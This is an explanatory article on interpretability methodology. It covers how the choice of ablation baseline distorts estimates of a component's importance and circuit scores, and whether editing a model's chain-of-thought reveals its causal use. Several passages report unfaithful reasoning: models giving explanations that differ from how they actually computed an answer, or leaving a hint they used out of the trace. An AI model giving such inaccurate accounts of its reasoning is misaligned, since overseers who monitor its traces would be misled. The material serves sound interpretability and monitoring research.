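# Ablation baselines and whether editing a model's reasoning tests its causal use

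## What does it mean to test a cause inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether that reasoning produces the answer or only accompanies it. They usually test this by changing the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer. Similarly, researchers who study a model's internal parts overwrite a part and look at the output. In both cases the experimenter has to replace what was removed, and the result depends on the replacement.

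The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and 126 in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" just before it. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both components add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, without erasing what is already there, and every later layer takes its input from that total (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).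 The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They differ from one input to the next, while the model's weights are set by training and stay the same. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

To generate more tokens, the software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes this way before its final answer, and one such text is called a trace. When the model reaches the answer, its input contains the question followed by the trace. The attention heads can draw on both, so the answer could come from the trace or directly from the question.

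A model can do an easy sum without writing out its reasoning, but for hard problems the question alone is not enough. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and that token is fed back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. They add that even when the model needs the trace, other relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

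### Observing and intervening

If the answers in a thousand traces nearly always agree with the reasoning above them, that is a correlation, and it would look the same if the reasoning had no effect on the answers. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, such as editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal processes alone. Its example is a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose we add a pressure gauge to the gas line. Its needle would rise and fall with how well the meat is cooked, but moving the needle by hand would not change the meat, whereas changing the flame would. With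 the knob on high (3), the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If we force the flame down to 1 without touching the knob, the gas level stays at 3 and the meat comes out rare.

Experiments on models follow the same procedure. The experimenter runs the model, sets one quantity to a chosen value, and runs it again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. This showed only a correlation between the pattern and the bridge. The team then held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. This showed that the pattern can affect the model's output. But the model never reaches that value by itself,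 so the result gives little evidence of how much the pattern contributes in ordinary use.

The same method works on text. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026), the experimenters intercepted the reasoning of a model that makes navigation decisions from images and replaced it with a fixed text of their choosing. They kept the images, instructions and weights the same. They argue that any change in the decision must then come from the content of the reasoning.

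### Every removal is a replacement

Ablation is an intervention that replaces the value of part of a model, or part of its input, to measure what that part contributes. The replacement value or text is called the baseline. Setting a part to zero is also a replacement, because the next layer must still receive a number in that place. Another possible baseline is the part's average over many inputs.

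Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect as a subtraction:

Δ = P(model with the part ablated) − P(intact model)

Here P is the model's average error on some task. The intact run is the same for every baseline, but the other run contains the baseline, so changing the baseline can change Δ for the same part. On the grill, a high flame adds two steps of cooking compared with a low flame and three compared with no flame, so it has no single contribution that holds for every comparison.

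The spread can be much wider in real models. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences where the model has to supply the right person's name. They replaced each component's output with zero, and also with the constant they found did the least damage. For the median component, that constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero did, so the component looked about nine times as important when zero was the baseline.

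Deleting a model's written reasoning can also overstate how much the content matters, because deletion changes the format too. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation or hold back. When its reasoning was removed entirely, the model intervened almost every time. The experiments then compared complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler. Disrupting the usual format was enough to move the model toward its no-reasoning behavior. Keeping the first half of the original text moved the decisions back, so the content did have an effect of its own, but a modest one.

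A baseline can also put the model in a state unlike those that occur in training or normal use. This difference is called distribution shift. The encyclopedia entry mentions pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match as one way to set the flame regardless of the gas. The kerosene would presumably also affect the taste of the steak, so a cook who blamed the flame for the change in taste would be wrong.

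Combining normal activations can still produce such a shift. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, the normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the center. The researchers extend the proof to most other shapes and measure shifts in three common methods. They do not conclude that these methods are wrong, because some shifts fall in directions that have no effect on the rest of the network, and whether a shift does harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

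### Can it, does it, and is it true?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model a problem about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. What share of all Huhulians has at least four? In shortened form, the model's trace went like this:

Thirty percent of Huhulians have a television, and 24 percent of those have four or more. So 7.2 percent of all Huhulians have four or more televisions (0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072).

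The model chose 7.2 percent, which is correct. The researchers then put a mistake into the second sentence, so that it gave 20 percent, and let the model carry on from there. It worked out 6 percent, found no such option among the five on offer, and settled for 4.67 percent. (The right answer was in fact slightly nearer to 6.)

The text of the trace clearly could change the answer in this instance, but it may not normally do so. Causal use is the dependence of the answer on the content of the trace in the model's normal operation, when nobody edits the trace. The model might have multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 while processing the question, before it wrote a word, and it might have answered 7.2 percent with or without the working. In that case, the edit showed that a false sentence can cause a wrong answer, but not whether the true sentence had contributed to the original one. The trace comes before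 the answer, but as Lanham and colleagues point out, that order does not make the trace the cause of the answer.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) expresses the difficulty in symbols, with e₁ for the problem, e₂ for the reasoning step and e₃ for the solution. A model that goes step by step computes e₃ from e₂ alone, while a model that skips the step computes e₃ from e₁ and would write the same solution whatever e₂ contained. As long as e₂ follows correctly from e₁, both models write identical chains, so reading the chains can't distinguish them. The experimenter has to make e₁ and e₂ disagree, as the false 20 percent did. But a model that rarely makes mistakes will rarely have encountered such a disagreement. The edit that distinguishes the two mechanisms therefore tends to introduce distribution shift, which seems to cause most of the problems with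 editing traces.

Faithfulness is how accurately the trace represents the process that produced the answer. A trace can determine the answer without being very faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical model asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint. The answer could depend entirely on that last step, but the trace would not show where the number came from.

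They also describe a real case from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it isn't evidence about a trace written before the answer. It does show that a model can give a standard explanation for an answer it computed differently.

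A trace could also be accurate but have no effect on the answer. If the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 before writing anything and then wrote down that multiplication, the trace would describe the computation correctly, but deleting it would change nothing. Lanham and colleagues allow that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed may still be faithful. Barez and colleagues do not, because they require faithful reasoning to have a causal role and to be complete and logically sound. A model that made a mistake and recorded it accurately would fail the soundness condition, which they call "not a strict requirement" shortly before treating all the conditions as jointly necessary. It is simpler to treat causal influence and faithfulness as separate properties, as *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does when it notes that a trace can affect behavior without explaining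 what happens inside the model. An experiment that edits the text bears most directly on whether the text can change the answer. Showing causal use also requires an argument about the replacement, and showing faithfulness requires evidence about the computation as well.

### On-policy and off-policy text

A model's policy is its tendency to choose one continuation over another. Macar and colleagues call an intervention on a trace on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text given the text before it. On-policy resampling always meets this condition, because the experimenter cuts the trace at some point and has the same model continue from there. An off-policy edit inserts text that the model would be unlikely to write at that point. The Huhulian mistake is probably off-policy, because a different model wrote it and a competent solver with "24%" in front of it would seldom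 write 20.

Macar and colleagues class a sentence from a different context as off-policy, even if the same model wrote it. The navigation experimenters took their replacement trace from the model's own outputs, and they say this kept it statistically consistent with the training distribution. But they put the same text, about a right-turn exit sign, into every navigation sample. The model would probably not have written that text when shown a road with no such exit, so by Macar and colleagues' standard the trace was off-policy in many of the scenes. Some of its effect may come from the clash between the text and the view.

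The way reasoning models are trained gives us reason to expect a model to handle such text differently from its own. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a trace and an answer, and the reward depends on the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that this training shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. During this training the model continues only its own traces, so it gets little practice at continuing from a sentence that someone else has inserted into its reasoning.

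*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured something close to this using entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Five chat models wrote replies to the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed the replies from all five. Each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such pattern. The effect was close to zero in models of about two billion parameters and grew with model size.

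But reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation. In successive versions of another model, OLMo-3 32B, the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which does not train a model on its own fresh output, and reinforcement learning then widened it. The texts were also chat replies, not reasoning traces, so applying the result to edited reasoning is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

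In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the beginning of a train of thought that argued against one of its stable preferences, and let it continue. For instance, the model consistently chose indie games over blockbuster games, so the inserted text argued for blockbusters. In 48.6% of cases the model returned to its own preference, often without identifying the inserted text as foreign when asked. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have seen no change in those cases, and might have concluded that the model does not use its reasoning.

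## How can a replacement value make a component look too important?

In Li and Janson's test, zeroing the median component of GPT-2 small did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with a well-chosen constant. Neither replacement varied with the input, so both removed the same information. Most of the damage from zeroing must therefore have come from the choice of zero rather than the lost information.

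Let A(x) be the value that a component A takes on input x, and M(x) the model's output. M(x, a) is the output when the experimenter sets A to the value a and lets the later layers recompute. The loss measures how far M(x, a) is from M(x), not from the correct answer, so the intact model has a loss of zero and the effect Δ is the ablated model's average loss. E[ ] is an average over the task's inputs, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same collection.

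| Ablation | Ablated output | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | Everything, including what the part outputs on every input | A value the part may never produce |
| Mean | M(x, E[A(X′)]) | The variation between inputs | An average that may match no real input |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)) | The connection to the present input | Real information about a different input |
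| Counterfactual | M(x, A(π(x))), where π(x) is an altered copy of x | Whatever differs between x and its copy | The altered details |
| Gaussian noise | M(x, A(x) + Z), where Z is random | Some of the signal, depending on the size of the noise | A random disturbance |
| Optimal | M(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant with the lowest average loss | The variation between inputs | As little false information as one constant can |

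*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into a reference mean and the deviation from that mean on a given input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Training fitted the later layers to a total that includes the mean, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head was doing nothing specific to this input. An output of zero also isn't equivalent to "no information" for the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeat an older warning that the zero point is arbitrary.

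Counterfactual ablation needs a hand-made altered copy of each input. For a sentence in which Alice and Bob find a bone and Alice gives it to someone, Li and Janson's copy has Charlie and David find the bone and keeps every other word. Most of the replacement then agrees with the original sentence. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement still carries information about the original, and they say the same of Gaussian noise. In a total ablation, such as zero, mean, resample or optimal ablation, the replacement is independent of the input. Good copies can also be hard to construct. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" moves every later word along by one place, so the activations no longer line up.

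Even a mean can leak information about the original input. If only one sentence in the collection is long enough to reach a certain position, the mean at that position is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by taking a single mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model outputs A + B, where A is 5 or 7 with equal chance, and the loss is the squared error. B is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the error is just the replacement minus A. Under zero ablation the error is 5 or 7 in size, and the average loss is (25 + 49)/2 = 37. The mean is 6, which is always off by 1, so its loss is 1. Resampling draws 5 or 7 again. Half the time it happens to match, and half the time it is off by 2 and costs 4, for an average of 2. For a constant a in general,

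loss = (a − 6)² + 1

which is lowest at a = 6. The best constant is therefore the mean, with a loss of 1.

The 1 in the formula is the loss from not knowing whether A is 5 or 7, and no constant can avoid it. The other 36 points of the zero-ablation loss come from the distance between zero and A's average value, 6. Resampling uses only values that A takes, but its average loss is still twice that of always using 6, because it picks the wrong value half the time and each wrong value gives a loss of 4.

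Replacing a component with its mean can make it look important even when the output doesn't depend on which of its usual values it takes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement under squared error if the output depends linearly on the component. But suppose the output is A², where A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is always 1. Mean ablation sets A to 0, a value it never takes, which changes the output to 0 and gives a loss of 1. Resampling A gives +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the loss is 0. The best constant, either +1 or −1, also gives a loss of 0. Real networks are highly nonlinear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

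The first example also suggests that the choice between zero and mean should hardly matter when a part's mean is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found roughly this pattern after ablating the units most involved in grammatical agreement. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were tiny, and the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero. Much of the literature on ablation uses GPT-2, for which zero may be an especially bad baseline.

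### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the performance loss from an ablation into two effects. The deletion effect is the loss from removing information that the part carried. The spoofing effect is the loss from false or inconsistent information that the baseline adds. A spoofing baseline may lead the model to treat the input x as a different input. It may also contradict the information about x from the remaining parts, giving later layers a combination they never had to handle in training.

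False information can do far more harm than missing information. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on a component A to tell the inputs apart and normally gives the right label a probability of 1. Without A's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured as the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts A's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. A does matter, but the infinite loss exaggerates how much, because only 0.69 is due to deleting A's information.

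The inserted value in that example was normal, so spoofing can happen without distribution shift, and not every shift causes spoofing. Li and Janson think it often makes little sense to ask whether an internal component's state is out of distribution. One neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would never occur naturally.

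How much a method spoofs also depends on the inputs. The main test uses indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should supply "John". The sentences follow several templates, so resampling may take activations from "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument, and Charlie said to" and put them into the sentence about Alice and the bone, where they clash at nearly every position. In another task, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Those sentences all share one template, and resampling does relatively little damage.

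Training the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, can prevent spoofing. The model then learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is providing no information. But this produces a different model, and Li and Janson expect it to spread the same work over many components, which would make the model harder to interpret.

### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation keeps the model as it is and looks for a better constant:

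a\* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss(M(X, a), M(X))]

Li and Janson want to know the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, so they use the replacement value that reduces performance least. If two replacement values both remove all information about the input and one reduces performance more, the missing information cannot explain the difference.

Their proof that a\* gives the lowest loss of any total ablation is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter always uses the constant a. Now consider a random replacement R that is independent of the input, such as a resampled activation. On the occasions when R equals a, the inputs are still a typical sample of the task, so the average loss on those occasions is g(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value:

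g(a\*) ≤ E[g(R)] = Δ

Zero and the mean are single constants, so the inequality covers them too. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, because that replacement depends on x and might give the model useful information.

Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over g(a\*) to spoofing, since the constant a\* contains no more information about the input than the other baselines do. In the A + B example, the excess is 36 of the 37 points under zero ablation and 1 of the 2 points under resampling. There is no formula for a\* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss. The loss they report is therefore at or above the true minimum.

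They applied six methods to all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely each method's ordering of the components matches the ordering under counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the average over the altered sentences as the replacement value.

| Baseline | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this baseline's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
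|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

By this argument, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the mean-ablation loss for the median component and more than four fifths of the resampling loss. Zero ablation inflated the losses too, and its low correlation means it also ranked the components rather differently.

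The correlations support optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson think it may be the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because most of the replacement fits the sentence. But the two methods differ sharply on some components. Their median losses are close, while the mean loss is 0.0296 for counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 for optimal ablation. The gap may come from heads that carry the names. Giving such a head its activation from the altered sentence would push the model toward "Charlie". This counts as spoofing, but a researcher looking for the heads that carry names might want that effect.

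Gaussian noise can make a component look more or less important than it is. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method for finding where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", added noise to the numbers representing the subject, and then restored the normal activations of a few layers to see how much the probability of "Paris" recovered. Li and Janson repeated this with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The constant removed the subject more thoroughly. It cut the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise cut it to 12.3%.

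They then restored five neighboring attention layers at a time at the last word of the prompt. With the constant, the best group (layers 30 to 34) recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no group recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The noise made layers of little importance look more useful and the most important layers look less useful.

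### What the minimum leaves out

Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. A part might always convey something specific, such as a name, in which case every constant would also convey some name and none would be neutral. The constant is also fitted to one task. A low loss on sentences about Mary and John shows that the model doesn't need the part's output to vary on those sentences, but the part may still be essential elsewhere.

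When researchers ablate many parts at once, fitted constants may also bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, as Li and Janson concede. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many unused mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and networks do sometimes compensate for a removed component, which is called self-repair.

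"Best performance without the part" is also only one meaning of importance, and Li and Janson accept that there may be no single correct one. In the A + B example, A contributes about 6 to every output, but optimal ablation gives it a score of 1 because the best constant supplies the 6. That score is right for measuring how much the output depends on A's variation, but wrong for measuring what happens if A disappears. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation on attention heads that emerge when a model learns to reason, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the sense tested by removing them completely.

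### Scores for whole circuits

The choice of baseline matters more when researchers test a circuit, a set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a task. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit, so baseline values replace most of the network. They then measure how much of the model's behavior remains and call this the circuit's faithfulness, which differs from the faithfulness of a reasoning trace.

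Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification in 2022. They measured how strongly the circuit preferred the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference, and it scored 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit again with small changes to the method. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of the mean, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only those where the circuit was supposed to be inactive. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the scores, and the median went well over 100% in the version that best matched the published circuit. In other versions, scores fell below 0%, meaning the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

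The score even rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It also varied greatly between individual sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Some such variation is expected, because mean ablation can be neutral on average and still disturb individual prompt pairs by different amounts, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows.

Some scores include the baseline a second time, to mark the bottom of the scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

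score = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m is the measure of performance and m(∅) is its value with everything ablated. Suppose that the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If the fully ablated model scores 0, the circuit gets 75%. If another baseline drives the fully ablated model down to −4, the circuit gets 87.5%, even if its own result stays at 3.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny network for which the right answer was known, because its designers had compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of the preceding characters that are "x". The only information the program needs from one of its connections is the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys them and makes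 the connection essential. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but checked the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three of their search methods had seemed inaccurate. When Miller and colleagues used the same baseline for both steps, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the baseline partly defines the task. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take that mechanism for granted. Their conclusion explains the compiled network well, but it doesn't really explain why a score should depend on how many sentences were used to compute the mean. That dependence seems better described as fragility.

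A more disruptive baseline makes more of the network look necessary. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needed to predict the last letter of an acronym. With zero ablation as the test, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they made it 33% smaller, keeping only two attention heads and all the MLPs, and it still had perfect accuracy. They replaced each discarded component with a small stored constant. Their explanation is that zeroing a component is more likely to put later components in unfamiliar states.

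Li and Janson found something similar for circuits of 1,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. When they replaced the rest of the network with optimal constants, they could find circuits with 62% less loss than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. Handmade circuits also compared better with the circuits found by automatic search. Under the other baselines, the searches found circuits that were no larger than the handmade ones but had 70% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% and 42% less loss than the handmade ones. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other baselines had penalized good circuits for spoofing.

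A lenient baseline can also mislead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to obtain when activations were replaced with those from another input than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying" and less complete. Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is, by removing components that normally interfere with it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a Llama model retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero, but zeroing that set itself lowered accuracy by only 5.59%.

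Some findings hold up under more than one baseline. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads cut performance by 40.6% and mean ablation cut it by 36.3%, whereas zero ablation of five random heads cut it by about 6%. The near-zero averages in Llama models may help explain why the two baselines gave similar results.

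*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the broadest recent check, covering circuits for six tasks in five models. With zero ablation, circuits made of whole components were not specific to their task, because removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Both findings held when Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

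Some effect sizes did change. For neuron circuits found by one of the two search methods, the extra harm from removing a task's own circuit rose from 29.4 to 36.1 percentage points.

These conclusions held up better than the scores Miller and colleagues examined, probably because Li and Subramani compare removing one set of parts with removing another, using the same baseline for both. Some of the damage that the baseline does everywhere therefore cancels out. They also kept the circuits fixed and changed only the test, and did not try resampling or optimal constants. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise keeps its sets of attention heads fixed, but tests them by removal and by patching in two directions, and reports how much the effect depends on the choice of test.

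## How can an ablation hide influence or confirm the wrong mechanism?

An ablation may show almost no effect even when the component matters. The baseline may still contain the information the experimenter meant to remove, another component may supply the same signal, or later components may offset the loss. An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason, by working through a part of the network that the model doesn't normally use.

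In the compiled network that Miller and colleagues examined, resampling left the position information intact because it was the same for every input. Mean ablation also preserves constant information, so its result depends on the reference set, the collection of inputs that supplies the baseline. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of every name when the next word should be a name, and adds 0 otherwise. If the reference set contains only sentences about Mary and John that call for a name, A's mean is 4 and mean ablation changes nothing when a name is due. If half of the sentences call for a name, the mean is 2 and each name's score falls by 2. If none do, it falls by 4. A result of zero with the first set means only that A doesn't help to tell those sentences apart.

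Redundancy can hide a component under any baseline. Suppose A and B both output 1, and the next layer passes on the larger of the two. Setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, and so does setting B to 0. Setting both to 0 brings the output down to 0. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Restoring a component can reveal what removing it did not: if both start at 0, restoring A alone brings the output back to 1. (If the next layer passed on the smaller value instead, removing either component would show the full effect and restoring just one would show nothing.)

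### Self-repair

In self-repair, other components change their behavior when one is removed, unlike B in the redundancy example, which does the same thing with or without A. Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, where attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup heads took over some of the copying, and heads that normally make the right name less likely did so less strongly.

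McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout training, which forces a network to cope with missing parts, isn't necessary for it. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of whichever token the model currently ranks highest.

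Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary training text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token if no later component responds to it. Then

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation accurately measures how much worse the model does without the head, but it understates the head's contribution when the model is intact.

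Self-repair appeared in many later layers across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head. Part of it came from rescaling rather than from other heads or MLPs. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the enlargement is 2% and the correct token's score was 15, the remaining signal gains about 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss of a head worth 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

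How often the rescaling enlarges the remaining signal depends on the ablation baseline. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the rescaling enlarged the signal about 91% of the time under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been supporting that token.

### The dose axis

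Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by a team at Lexsi Labs (October 2026), proposes one. The team asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, the team found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They call these neurons the core.

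They then set the core to different values and watched how later parts of the model responded. To compare the values, they put them on a single scale, the dose λ:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the core's clean value on the statement, v is the value the experimenter sets, and m is the midpoint between a and the clean value on the partner statement. If a core neuron has a clean value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, m is 4.

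| Value set by the experimenter | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 (clean) | −1 (opposite class) |
| 4 | 0 (midpoint) | 0 (midpoint) |
| 2 | −1 (opposite class) | +1 (clean) |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation removes the difference between the two statements by setting both to the same value. But zero would be neutral only if it were the midpoint between their clean values. Here it lies beyond the false statement's clean value, so ablation pushes the true statement past the opposite-class value and makes the false statement's value more extreme.

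Mean ablation over equal numbers of true and false statements gives an average dose of about 0, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. For example, if a pair has values of 5.1 and 4.9, the midpoint is 5, and replacing the first statement's value with an overall mean of 4.7 gives a dose of −3. The largest dose in the team's data had an absolute value of 5.1. In a separate test on GPT-2, mean ablation gave doses outside −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs at one core head and 40% at another.

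Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1, which changes little, if the value comes from a statement of the same class, and a dose near −1 if it comes from the opposite class. The two outcomes are about equally likely. If the values come from unrelated text, the average dose depends on the neuron's usual level. When that level is near zero, this kind of resampling amounts to zero ablation plus noise.

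The team's law describes how a later part of the model responds to the dose:

E = own + γλ

The team studied "directions", which are single neurons or other small units that each write a fixed pattern to the residual stream. E is how much a direction supports the right verdict. To measure E, they replaced the direction's value with its value on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recorded how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. The slope γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core, and "own" is what the direction contributes at dose 0.

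Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the clean model E is −1, so the direction works against the right verdict. E rises to +0.5 at dose 0 and +2 at dose −1. The same rule produces all three values. The direction counteracts the core's signal in proportion to its strength, so it counteracts less when the signal weakens. Someone who only compared the direction's effect before and after ablating the core would see it switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might wrongly conclude that the direction had started acting as a backup. The team calls directions with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

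The team found approximately straight lines, whereas a real backup that switched on only when the core failed would give a curve that was flat at first and then rose. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves, as the team acknowledges.

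Directions whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the connection was part of the trained model and not a product of the intervention.

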